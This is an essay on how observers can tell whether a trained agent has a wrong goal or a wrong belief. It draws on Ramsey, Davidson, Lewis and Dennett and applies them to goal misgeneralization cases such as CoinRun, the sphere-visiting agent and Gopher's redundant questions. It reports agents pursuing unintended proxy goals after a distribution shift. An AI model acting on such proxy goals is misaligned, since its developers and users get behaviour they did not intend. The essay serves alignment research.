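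1. Find a neutral proposition that the agent believes to degree one half. Suppose the agent prefers sun to snow, and P is neutral. Offer a choice between "sun if P, snow if not" and "snow if P, sun if not". If the agent is indifferent, and b is its degree of belief in P, then b·u(sun) + (1 − b)·u(snow) = b·u(snow) + (1 − b)·u(sun). This rearranges to (2b − 1)(u(sun) − u(snow)) = 0. Sun and snow differ in value, so b must be 1/2.
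2. Use P as a fair coin to compare differences in value. If the agent prefers "A if P, D if not" to "B if P, C if not", then u(A) + u(D) is greater than u(B) + u(C). The gap between A and B is therefore greater than the gap between C and D.
3. Build a scale. Give sun the value 1 and snow the value 0. If the agent is indifferent between cloud for certain and "sun if P, snow if not", cloud gets 0.5. If it is indifferent between drizzle and "cloud if P, snow if not", drizzle gets 0.25, and so on.
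4. Measure other beliefs against the scale. Let Q be that Labour wins the next election. If the agent is indifferent between drizzle for certain and "sun if Q, snow if not", its degree of belief in Q is 0.25. In general, if it is indifferent between Z for certain and "X if Q, Y if not", its degree of belief in Q is (u(Z) − u(Y)) / (u(X) − u(Y)).

Q need not be neutral if the outcomes are specific enough to include everything the agent cares about. Otherwise, the agent's feelings about a Labour government would get mixed into the value of the sunshine.

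The procedure assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. Ramsey knew this, and called the theory a useful approximation that "cannot be made adequate to all the facts". If an agent plans badly, an observer who follows the four steps may still get numbers from its choices, but they will misdescribe its beliefs. Bradley defends Ramsey by arguing that he was showing how to measure belief if the theory of action is right, not trying to justify the theory.

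The philosopher Richard Jeffrey raised a second difficulty. The choices only make sense to someone who thinks an election result could bring about sunshine. Persuading people of this changes their beliefs, so the observer ends up measuring the altered ones. Bradley instead asks people which possibility they would prefer to be true, without pretending that anyone can deliver it. This works for people who can reflect and answer questions. Bradley notes that a method that only records choices applies equally well to earthworms. An agent that can only move around a game is like an earthworm in this respect, because an observer can record its choices but cannot ask what it would prefer to be true.

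Baccelli criticizes the neutral proposition itself. If an observer calls P neutral because the agent does not mind swapping prizes between P and not-P, the same indifference also fits an agent who gives P a probability of one third and values every prize twice as much if P is true. If "neutral" instead means that the agent does not care whether P is true, step 1 works, but choices among bets cannot establish that the agent doesn't care. Baccelli writes that Ramsey's approach solves the problem only if one "equates solving a problem with assuming that it is solved".

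Bradley thinks the assumption is modest. Savage needed every outcome to have the same value in every state, while Ramsey needed only a few propositions that the agent doesn't care about, and whether there is a dust storm on Mars comes close enough for most people. Bradley also accepts preferences about how the world should be as evidence, whereas Baccelli considers only choices.

Dust storms are a safe choice for people because an observer already knows much about what people care about, but nobody has the same background knowledge about a newly trained network.

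Many economists hold that choices can reveal beliefs only if the agent can influence which state comes about. In the umbrella example, suppose a device guarantees a dry day but lowers the agent's utility by 1, half the nuisance of carrying an umbrella for nothing. The rain-hater uses it, because −1 is better than −1.5, but the pessimist does not, because −1 is worse than −0.5. The two agents, who made the same choices about every umbrella and every bet, now choose differently. Baccelli argues that such influence is sufficient but not necessary, because some agents who depart from expected utility reveal their beliefs without it.

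### Charity and humanity

The American philosopher Donald Davidson considered a harder version of the problem, in which the observer doesn't know the agent's language either. What people say depends on both what they believe and what their words mean. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes him as saying that an interpreter starting from scratch "must somehow deliver simultaneously a theory of belief and a theory of meaning".

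In Davidson's example, a companion sees a ketch, a kind of two-masted sailing boat, and admires the "yawl", a slightly different kind. The companion may have mistaken one for the other, but if the boat is close and their eyesight is good, they more plausibly use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. This reading keeps the companion's belief true by changing what the interpreter takes "yawl" to mean. Davidson generalised it into a principle of charity, by which an interpreter attributes beliefs to a speaker that are mostly true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards. He considered charity necessary because someone can be mistaken about boats only if they have many true beliefs about boats and water. Without those beliefs, an observer would have no reason to say that the mistake was about boats.

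That argument supports charity about a person's beliefs as a whole, but it gives little support for charity about any single belief. Richard Grandy showed in 1973 that maximizing truth can give the wrong answer. Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The only man in view with a martini glass is drinking water and is not a philosopher. In the garden, where Paul cannot see him, a philosopher is drinking the party's only martini. To maximize truth, we would have to interpret Paul as talking about the man in the garden, because then he is right. But Paul has no way of knowing about that man, and he has made an understandable mistake about the one in front of him.

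Grandy instead proposed a principle of humanity. Under this principle, an interpreter should attribute a pattern of beliefs, desires, and connections between them and the world that is as similar as possible to the interpreter's own. The interpreter can attribute false beliefs where a person in the same position would have them. The principle assumes that the interpreter and the agent are similar enough for the comparison to work, which is reasonable when, for example, one guest at a party interprets another.

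David Lewis's "Radical Interpretation" (1974) describes an imagined observer who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out from them what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis constrains the observer's answer in several ways. His rationalization principle requires the observer to attribute beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does. His form of charity requires the observer to attribute the beliefs and desires that Karl ought to have, given his life history, including the evidence he has met. The remaining constraints mostly concern language.

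Carrying an umbrella is equally reasonable for the rain-hater and the pessimist, so the rationalization principle cannot distinguish them, but Lewis's principle of charity can. If Karl has just heard a reliable forecast that gives a one-in-four chance of rain, he ought to believe it, so he is probably the rain-hater. This information comes from what happened to Karl before he chose, so the attribution no longer depends only on his choices. But the observer has to assume that Karl responds to evidence as he should.

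### Dennett's recipe and real irrationality

Daniel Dennett turned the same idea into a method of prediction, which he called the intentional stance. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe and then what it ought to want, given its place in the world and its purpose. The predictor then expects the system to do whatever would best serve those desires if those beliefs were true. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this method predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. To exclude thermometers, he added that the method must predict the system's behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or a designed device would.

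Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this view to language agents, which combine a language model with a written record of observations, plans and goals. In Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, one agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that little would unify these many conversations without the goal. The goal is easier to attribute here than in CoinRun because it is also written in the agent's record, where an observer can compare it with the behaviour.

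Stephen Stich objected in 1981 that Dennett's method cannot account for the ordinary ways people are irrational. He and Dennett argued over the example of a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and hands back 11 cents instead of 13. An observer who insists that the boy is rational must look for a belief that makes 11 cents the right change, such as that the glass costs 14 cents. Stich's simpler explanation is that the boy made an arithmetic mistake. Stich favoured describing other people by their similarity to ourselves, including the mistakes we make, which is close to Grandy's principle.

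Dennett replied that an observer cannot tell what the boy believes from his mistake alone. The boy may have misread the coin or slipped in subtraction, and he will react differently in each case when a customer points out the error. Dennett is right that this reaction matters, but it helps only an observer who still considers bad arithmetic possible, and a strict rule of attributing rational beliefs would have excluded that possibility. This is a serious problem for an observer sorting failures, because bad arithmetic is a lack of capability, and an observer following the rule would misclassify it as a false belief or an odd desire.

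### How a joint definition can be harmless

Some philosophers accepted the circularity and tried to show that it is harmless. In 1984, Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also quote, defined desire and belief in terms of each other. On his account, people desire something if they tend to do what would bring it about, supposing their beliefs were true. They believe something if they tend to do what would satisfy their desires, supposing it and their other beliefs were true. These definitions rule out some combinations of belief and desire. For example, someone who carries an umbrella cannot be sure of sunshine and want only to keep their hands free. But the definitions still allow that the person either hates rain or is pessimistic about the weather.

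Lewis had shown in 1972 how such definitions can work. He imagined a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to commit a murder, and who describes what each did to and with the others. The detective describes X by mentioning Y, and Y by mentioning X, but the listeners can still identify them by checking whether any three people fit the whole story. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard are the only three who do, the listeners know who X, Y and Z are.

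Mental words can work in the same way. Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, illustrates this with pain. Pain tends to cause a desire to be rid of it and a belief about how to do so, so a definition seems to need the words "desire" and "belief". Lewis's method replaces all three words with variables:

There are internal states x₁, x₂ and x₃ such that bodily damage tends to cause x₁, and x₁ tends to cause x₂, x₃, wincing and moaning.

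A person is in pain if they have three such states and are in x₁. The definition now contains no mental words. Philosophers call a sentence of this form a Ramsey sentence, after the same Frank Ramsey. It is also compatible with Stich's point because it describes only what *tends* to happen, so a state can keep its usual role and still sometimes fail to have its usual effects.

This deliberately simple example shows where the method can fail. Swapping x₂ and x₃ leaves the sentence true, so the sentence does not distinguish the desire from the belief. The definition needs clauses that give them different roles, for instance that seeing rain tends to cause the belief that it is raining, whatever the person wants. A joint definition is harmless if it is tied to things an observer can identify independently, such as damage and wincing, and if exactly one set of internal states fits it. A network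 that turns pictures into actions may have no separate states for the roles of belief and desire, in which case nothing in the network fits the definition.

Schlosser argues that behaviourists can also use this solution, provided their definitions can refer to the physical basis of a disposition, such as the molecular arrangement that makes a glass fragile. This would remove the circularity in Ryle's gardener example, but the observer would have to examine the gardener's internal physical state.

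### Whether the answer depends on the observer

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett compared beliefs to patterns in noisy data and did not think they had to be separate internal states. He argued that a pattern is real if someone can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every point, even if the description gets some points wrong. Two observers may find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and one more accurate, and both may make money by betting on their predictions. Dennett accepted that there might be no further fact about which observer was right. He still regarded the patterns as real, because an observer who missed them would lose those bets.

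Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, draw a more sceptical conclusion. They examine a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimizing for that goal. The standard example is a mouse in a maze with cheese. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, wandering at random reaches the black hole as well as any other behaviour, so whether the mouse counts as seeking it depends on how the observer sets up the model. Even with cheese in the maze, a mouse that heads straight for it might want this piece, any cheese, something yellow or just an end to its hunger.

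Adding a second mouse makes it harder to tell goals from capabilities. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what each mouse thinks the other is thinking. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a chosen model fits a system and cannot be considered objective.

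They also doubt that goals can be found inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This only weakly supports their view that systems do not directly encode goals, because, as they partly concede, a different classifier might have succeeded. Running each network on examples from both tasks would also be a far easier way to find out what it had learned.

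Their argument about models is stronger, but it does not show that every attribution of goals is equally good. Once an observer has fixed the list of possible goals and the rule for comparing them, how well each goal predicts the behaviour is a matter of fact. In a related argument, "Agency Is Frame-Dependent" (Abel et al., 2025) claims that whether a system counts as an agent can be settled only relative to a frame of reference. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and people who agree on one can still be wrong about how fast a train is going. Dennett could accept nearly all of this. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a fact that holds relative to a model should be called objective.

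Cases are harder when two descriptions predict equally well. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that descriptions which yield the same preferences need not be psychologically equivalent. On that view, the rain-hater and the pessimist have different minds even if nobody ever offers them a way to stop the rain. Someone who thinks that beliefs are only a tool for prediction can treat the two as descriptions of the same agent, at least until the device that guarantees a dry day becomes available.

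## Assuming that the agent's beliefs are true

Researchers rarely measure what a trained agent believes before they attribute a goal to it. They usually assume that it knows where things are and how its world works. Under this assumption, an agent that walks past a coin must have known the coin was there, so it cannot have wanted the coin much.

In the corridor, the coin is in cell 2 and the agent walks to cell 7. Assuming that the agent's beliefs are true rules out one of the four possible agents, the one that wants the coin and thinks it is in cell 7. The cell-7 seeker, the bad planner and the right-mover all remain, because each would walk to cell 7 without a false belief. An observer who concludes that the agent has a wrong goal is therefore also assuming that it has a goal and plans competently.

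Bayes' rule shows how little the walk itself contributes. Let M be the mistaken coin-seeker and C the cell-7 seeker:

P(M | walk) / P(C | walk) = [P(walk | M) / P(walk | C)] × [P(M) / P(C)].

Both agents would certainly walk to cell 7, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the walk doesn't change the odds. An observer who thought false beliefs three times as likely as odd goals before the walk should still think so afterwards. Assuming that the agent's beliefs are true sets P(M) to zero before the agent takes a step.

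### Rational expectations

Economists have long used a similar assumption, which they call rational expectations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods from economics and machine learning that infer preferences from sequences of choices. These methods describe a decision maker by a reward function, a set of beliefs about what each action leads to, and a discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Behaviour alone cannot determine all three. With S states and A actions, a policy has S(A − 1) free parameters, while the reward function, beliefs and discount factor together have 1 + S(A − 1) + S²A by Rawat and Rust's count. With seven cells and three moves (left, right and stay), the policy's 14 parameters would have to determine 162.

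Under rational expectations, the decision maker's beliefs are assumed to equal the real probabilities, which an observer can estimate from data. In the corridor this removes 147 of the 162 unknowns, and economists often treat the discount factor as known too, which leaves 14. The policy also contains 14 numbers, but the two counts match only if the observer is assumed to know the reward of one action in every cell. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the estimated rewards can fit past behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions in a new environment.

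The assumption of rational expectations is easiest to defend for people who have made the same kind of decision for years and suffered the consequences of their mistakes. A trained agent also has plenty of experience, but only of its training situations. A distribution shift takes it outside that experience, so the assumption is weakest when an observer needs it to classify a failure.

An observer can also assume the goal and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues, who estimated what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. The researchers could do this because it was reasonable to assume that a server wants to win, and because they restricted the form the beliefs could take. An observer who took the same approach to CoinRun would assume that the agent wants the coin and conclude that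 it believes the coin is at the right-hand end.

### A coin the agent "might not recognize"

Langosco and colleagues introduce goal misgeneralization with an agent that "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere" and competently goes to the wrong place. They classify this as a wrong goal, but the quoted words, taken literally, describe a failure of perception. A driver who walks past their own car because it is covered in snow still wants to find it.

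The wording may just be loose, since the paper elsewhere describes the agent as ignoring the coin. But its formal test of the definition, in a small grid, also could not have distinguished an agent with a different goal from one that is mistaken about where its goal is. The goal-seekers in the test want to reach different squares, and none is wrong about where its target is. An agent that heads efficiently for the square where the goal used to be can therefore only be classified as wanting to be in that square.

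Assuming that the agent's beliefs are true is partly defensible in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues' network saw one frame at a time and had no memory of where earlier coins had been, so a false belief about the coin would have to be a fixed tendency in its weights to act as if the coin were at the right-hand end. Probably nothing inside such a network distinguishes wanting the coin and always believing it is on the right from wanting to reach the right-hand end. If nothing does, then the true-belief assumption is a convention for describing the agent, and there is no further cause of the agent's failure for an observer to discover.

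The convention still matters when fixing a network. If a network fails to detect coins away from the wall, it might need better vision, and an engineer could try making the coins larger or brighter. Better vision would not help a network that already detects the coins but has learned to do nothing about them.

### Visible rewards and a misleading partner

The sphere-visiting agent that Shah and colleagues studied kept following a misleading partner although it could observe its reward falling. The question here is whether the agent believed what the falling reward indicated, which was that it was visiting the spheres in the wrong order. Each test world held five target spheres, and every visit to a wrong sphere brought a penalty. In training, the reliable partner was only sometimes present and could vanish partway through, so the agent also learned to follow the order from memory. Following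 the partner earned no reward in itself, although training included a side task of predicting where the partner was.

In the tests, Shah and colleagues kept the partner present throughout and ran 100 random seeds with each kind of partner. They note that it is "straightforward in principle" for the agent to realise from its rewards that it is visiting the wrong places. They describe the agent's goal as imitating the demonstration.

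However, the agent can receive a penalty as input without having learned that a penalty means its partner is wrong, because no partner in training was ever wrong. Suppose the agent starts with odds of ε to 1 that its partner is misleading, and that each penalty is ten times as likely with a misleading partner as with a good one. After n penalties, the odds are ε × 10ⁿ to 1. If ε is one in a million, the agent needs six penalties to reach even odds. If ε is zero, no number of penalties is enough, and training gave the agent no reason to start with ε above zero. An agent that wanted to visit the spheres in the right order and trusted its partner completely would therefore follow the partner just as this one did.

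*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives an example of a football referee who has accurate information but doesn't believe it. His linesmen's reports are always correct, but he thinks someone has bribed them. When they report that a goal was onside, he discounts the report and rules it offside. He is honest and has all the information he needs, so the paper attributes his error to a lack of capability. The sphere-visiting agent may have made the opposite mistake, by trusting a bad source and disregarding a good one. If it did, the same reasoning would attribute its failure to a lack of capability, although Shah and colleagues use it as their main example of goal misgeneralization.

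The agent's use of memory does not show whether it wanted to imitate the demonstration or to visit the spheres correctly, because either goal would give it a reason to remember the order. An agent that only wanted to stay near its partner would have no such reason. The agent's developers suggested training with a wider range of partners so that the agent learns when to follow. Success would not settle the question either, because the training might have taught the agent that partners can be wrong, or it might have stopped the agent from wanting to imitate them.

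### Invisible coins and value estimates

Results from CoinRun seem to show more directly that the agent does not want the coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training runs and tested each trained agent over 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with the coin at the right-hand end earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible. Shah and colleagues infer that these agents normally hit the coin by accident on their way to the end.

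The inference is sound, and it rules out an agent that sees the coin, wants it and steers towards it. It does not show why the agent fails to steer towards the coin, because hiding coins in the middle of a level changes nothing whether the agent never notices them or notices them and does not care.

Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison with a slightly different result. They worked out how often an agent that ignored the coin would miss it and reach the end. Their agent did this somewhat less often, even when the coin had always been at the end in training. The coin may therefore have attracted the agent slightly, which would mean the network registered it at least some of the time.

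The second result comes from the network's critic. The network processes each picture once to produce two outputs. The actor chooses the next action, and the critic estimates the remaining reward, which the training algorithm uses to evaluate the actor's choices. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They concluded that the critic had learned to assign high value to the end of the level instead of the coin.

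A network that cannot pick out the coin would also give the same estimates with and without it. Another problem with treating the critic's output as a measure of what the agent wants is that the critic predicts reward, and a prediction is more like a belief than a desire. When the coin is halfway along a level and the right-hand end is empty, a high estimate at the end is false, because no reward will come. An observer could say that the agent wants reward and is mistaken about where it is.

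Langosco and colleagues also mapped which parts of the picture most affected the critic's estimate. The end wall affected it at least as much as the coin, though the coin sometimes stood out. This is weak evidence that the network represents the coin, because an estimate can be sensitive to some yellow pixels without the network representing them as a coin. The critic's estimates are also unreliable evidence about the actor, since the two favoured different places when the researchers let the agent walk through the end wall.

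A more direct approach would be to train a small classifier, known as a probe, to read the coin's position from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeded with coins in unfamiliar places, it would be hard to maintain that the agent cannot see them, although the information might still never reach the part of the network that chooses actions. A successful probe can also be ambiguous, because a probe trained on labelled examples may itself contain some of the knowledge it reveals, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*.

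### Inferring beliefs and goals together

An observer can also treat the agent's beliefs as unknown and estimate them along with its goal. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for simulated people choosing where to eat. They described each possible person by five things: initial beliefs, a utility function, a discount rate, the amount of randomness in the choices, and a type. The type specified whether the person discounted the future at all, and if so whether they foresaw their own changes of mind. Writing θ for one such combination and a for the observed actions, their program computed

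P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) P(θ),

so a combination became more probable if it made the actions more likely.

In one example, a person takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe instead of a shorter one past a donut shop. A noodle shop is closed, but the person may not know this. They may be avoiding the temptation of donuts, moving erratically, or hoping to get noodles because they believed the shop was open. The program keeps several explanations and infers how the person's preferences depend on their beliefs. If they firmly believed the noodle shop was open, they probably liked noodles a lot. If they did not believe it was open, the route is no evidence of whether they like noodles. Forty people wrote their own explanations of the route, and the three kinds that scored highest for them also scored highest for the program.

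This is more honest than assuming true beliefs, because it keeps the false belief as a possible explanation. But someone still has to assume which flaws an agent can have and how likely each is. In another example, a person chose the donut shop on two of three occasions and the vegetarian cafe on the third. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe, because it allowed for people who give in to temptation. A model that did not allow for this inferred a preference for donuts from the same trips. Of the 50 people who judged the same trips, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues treated this agreement as support, which is reasonable when the subject is a person. Such agreement would be weaker support for conclusions about a neural network, and they also called for standards other than human judgment.

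In the corridor, their method could also use the fact that the agent stays in cell 7 although there is no coin there. The simulated people update their beliefs from what they observe, so a coin-seeker who mistakenly expected the coin in cell 7 would see that the cell was empty and start looking elsewhere. Staying would therefore count against the hypothesis that the agent is a mistaken coin-seeker. But this only works if the agent learns from what it sees. A network with no memory might respond to cell 7 in the same way at every step, however long it had been there without a coin.

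*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) also infers goals and beliefs together. It models how an agent with a given goal and belief would act, then compares possible goal-belief pairs by how likely each makes the observed actions. The problem is still open in other settings. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring the rewards of several interacting agents, estimates predictive beliefs from their behaviour and then uses these to infer the rewards. It leaves inferring each agent's internal beliefs jointly with its reward to future work.

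*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) starts from Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone fits many combinations of reward and planner. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the researcher already knows the reward, and learning from these examples how behaviour reveals reward. Suitable examples are hard to find for trained networks. Researchers know which reward the CoinRun agent was trained on, but they are still trying to find out whether the agent pursues that reward.

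### From competence to an accurate model of the world

We might be able to prove, rather than assume, that a sufficiently capable agent's beliefs are true. Intuitively, an agent that succeeds at enough different tasks can hardly be wrong about how its world works, and Richens and colleagues formalized this intuition as a theorem.

Their agents receive a goal as an input, together with the history of what has happened so far, and choose an action. A goal can be a single step, such as reaching a certain state, or a sequence of steps. It can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent counts as competent up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if for every goal ψ of at most that depth

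P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves ψ).

The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, and its rules must not change. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other and must observe the state fully. Under these conditions, anyone who can query the agent's policy can work out an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another. For n greater than 1, the error satisfies

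|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5 and the agent fails at most 10% more often than necessary in this sense (δ = 0.1), the estimate is off by at most about 0.24 for goals of depth 11 and about 0.07 for depth 101. In the proof, the agent makes choices between two incompatible goals. A competent agent tends to pursue the one it is more likely to achieve, so the probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

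Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the procedure still recovered the environment with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see everything, agents that sometimes act at random, and less general agents.

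However, competence in this theorem means competence at goals the experimenter has specified. Richens and colleagues relate their result to two older problems. Planning finds a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from a policy and an environment. Their own procedure finds the environment from a policy and a goal. Each requires two of the three to be known, but an observer who does not know what a trained agent wants or believes has only the policy.

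The theorem is also compatible with false beliefs of the kind at issue in CoinRun. It concerns how actions change the state of the world, and it assumes that the agent fully observes that state. An agent could know how running and jumping move it and still fail to recognise a coin. Richens and colleagues add that they cannot make "deeper epistemological claims" about what the agent knows.

They do offer a version that recovers the agent's own beliefs about the world, true or false, instead of the real probabilities. It assumes that the agent is competent by the standard of those beliefs, meaning that it would do nearly as well as possible if they were true. This version would be useful for finding a coin-seeker with mistaken beliefs, but the experimenter still has to specify the goals and assume that the agent acts consistently with its beliefs.

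*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt about changes of environment instead of changes of goal. An agent is robustly capable if its policy is optimal for a given utility function under every possible distribution shift. As an agent approaches this ideal, its model of what causes what becomes arbitrarily close to the truth. The paper adds that if an agent's observations are enough to identify the true value of something, its best guess will always be right beyond some level of capability.

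These results hold for almost all environments that meet certain conditions. The agent must make one decision, and different circumstances must require different policies, because otherwise the agent could do well without knowing its circumstances. The decision must also not change anything else in the environment that affects utility. The corridor doesn't meet this last condition, because a step changes the agent's position, which determines whether it gets the coin. The paper cites later work that partly extends the theorem to such cases.

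The paper assumes, without proof, that an agent's beliefs about what it observes directly are true. If a variable that the agent observes has a certain value, the agent believes that it has that value. How much this assumes in CoinRun depends on what counts as an observation. If the agent observes the coin's position, the assumption rules out from the start a coin-seeker that is mistaken about where the coin is. If the agent observes only coloured pixels, it must infer the coin's position from them and could get it wrong.

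The paper notes that Richens and Everitt's results take the agent's utility function as given and fixed, so applying the theorem to the agent in the corridor requires choosing one. If utility comes from getting the coin, the agent fails after the shift, so it is not robustly capable and the theorem does not establish that its beliefs are true. If utility comes from reaching cell 7, the agent may well be robustly capable. But the best route to cell 7 is the same wherever the coin is, so this competence is no evidence that the agent knows where the coin is. To show that the agent knew about the coin and did not want it, an observer would need to find it competent at a task where the coin's position matters.

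It would be easier to test whether an agent can find the coin if the agent accepted goals as inputs. An experimenter could tell it to fetch the coin from cell 2, and if it reliably turned left and did so, that would show it could find the coin. The CoinRun agent receives only a picture of the game, so nobody can tell it what to fetch.

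## Assuming that the agent is good at what it is trying to do

An observer can't instruct the CoinRun agent to fetch the coin, but can watch where it goes and assume that it meant to go there. This assumes that the agent is good at whatever it is trying to do. The observer looks for a goal at which the agent's behaviour after the shift scores well, attributes that goal to the agent, and then cites the agent's success at that goal as evidence that it kept its capabilities. That success is not independent evidence, because the observer would have rejected any goal at which the agent did badly.

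Assuming that the agent is good at what it is trying to do applies interpretive charity, a principle philosophers proposed for understanding other people, to a trained policy. Davidson could argue that someone whose beliefs were mostly false would be impossible to interpret. There is no similar reason to think that a network in an unfamiliar situation is doing anything sensible, and the observer is trying to find out whether it is.

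### Why the list of permitted goals matters

Let J(π, G) be how well policy π does at goal G, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible score) to 1 (the best). An observer who picks the most flattering goal from a list 𝒢 reports the competence

C(π) = max J(π, G), over all goals G in 𝒢.

Adding a goal to the list can raise C but never lower it. If the list includes R_π, the reward function that Armstrong and Mindermann built from the policy's own actions, C is 1 for every deterministic policy, so every such agent counts as capable. Calling an agent capable is informative only if the observer limits the list in advance so that some agents would score badly on every goal in it.

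Even with a short list of permitted goals, too many agents can count as capable. Suppose the corridor has just seven permitted goals, "be in cell 1" to "be in cell 7", and an agent starts in cell 4 and chooses each move based only on which cell it is in. If the agent ever turns back, it will move between the same two cells forever. If it stops, it must have reached that cell without turning back, which is the shortest route. So every agent of this kind that stops is perfect at one of the seven goals, including an agent that never leaves cell 4.

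Fewer goals qualify for the list if the agent has to achieve each one from several starting points. An agent that stays wherever it is put achieves "be in cell 4" perfectly when it starts there, but fails from the other six cells. The agent that seeks cell 7 reaches it from all seven cells.

### What could make a goal non-trivial

Shah and colleagues chose only examples in which the model visibly kept some clear capabilities and there was "some non-trivial task on which the model achieves a near-optimal score". They did not say what makes a task non-trivial. Requiring competence is important in their account because they treat a model's goals in a given setting as the capabilities it shows there without further tuning, so a goal is by definition something the model does well.

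Langosco and colleagues use a looser standard, that a plausible proxy exists, but they do say which proxies they expect agents to learn. They expect the proxy to be easier to learn than the intended reward, because it depends on simpler features or provides more frequent feedback. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them caring more about things like food and love.

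Non-triviality could mean at least three things.

One possible condition is simplicity, which requires a goal to be much shorter than a full description of the behaviour. This would exclude R_π for CoinRun, which would have to specify which button to press for every possible picture, whereas "reach the right-hand end" takes only a few words. But "stay where you are" is also short, so the condition would admit agents that are merely stuck.

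Another criterion is usefulness in training, meaning that an agent pursuing the goal would have earned a high reward there. This excludes "stay where you are" in any game that rewards movement. It doesn't exclude R_π, because doing whatever a well-trained policy does would also have earned a high reward. Usefulness and simplicity therefore work better together than separately.

The third is familiarity. Reaching a wall, gathering keys and following a leader are things people do in games, so they come to mind easily and sound like goals. Familiarity probably influences more verdicts than people admit, and it is the hardest of the three to defend. The maze agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line had apparently learned something about colour, whereas a person given the same training might well have thought the task was about lines.

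| Goal an observer might attribute | Short to state? | Useful in training? | Familiar to people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the right-hand end (CoinRun) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do whatever this policy does (R_π) | No | Yes | No |
| Stay near the top of the map (flipped view) | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Touch anything that looks like a key (Keys and Chests) | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Ask at least one question before answering (arithmetic) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

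The last row comes from an experiment by Shah and colleagues with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten worked examples of arithmetic problems, each with exactly two unknown quantities that the model had to ask about. When they gave it problems with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked redundant questions like "What's 6?" before giving the answer. They describe its goal as querying the user at least once. This goal passes all three tests, even though a program that always printed one question would achieve it perfectly. None of the tests measures difficulty, which "non-trivial" would ordinarily suggest. Requiring difficulty would at least ensure that a high score was evidence of skill.

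### Two agents that got stuck

A charitable observer could say that the sphere-visiting agent kept its capabilities when its view was flipped, and that its goal was to be near the top of the map, where it got stuck. Its score on that goal is nearly perfect, because it got there and stayed.

The best reason to reject this reading is that the goal would have been useless in training, because an agent that settled near the top of the map would have visited few spheres. Shah and colleagues note that all the wrong goals in their main examples also fitted the behaviour in training, but their definition only requires a goal that fits after the shift. Requiring the goal to fit the behaviour in training as well would exclude this reading.

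A more inventive observer could still say that the agent wants to steer by its picture as if the picture were upright. Pursuing that goal would have earned full reward in training, and it might lead the agent to the top of the map when the picture is upside down. The observer can then keep calling the agent competent by treating its mistake as part of its goal.

In the doctoral thesis *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) applied the other label to an agent that got stuck. The thesis presents a way to train policies that are decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. One such agent learned to cross a small grid in which the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The tree was small enough to read. Its rules kept an empty square on the agent's left, which amounted to following the wall,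 and stopped the agent from stepping into lava, but none of them dealt with getting around lava. Marton concluded that the agent had not learned the task, and then moved the goal and the lava to random places. The agent got stuck on these grids, but a tree trained on randomised grids solved them.

Marton calls the first result goal misgeneralization, which the thesis describes as learning robust skills but following unintended goals. It is hard to see which skill the agent retained. It stayed out of the lava, but an agent that never moved would have done the same. By the standard Shah and colleagues applied to the flipped-view agent, the result was a capability failure.

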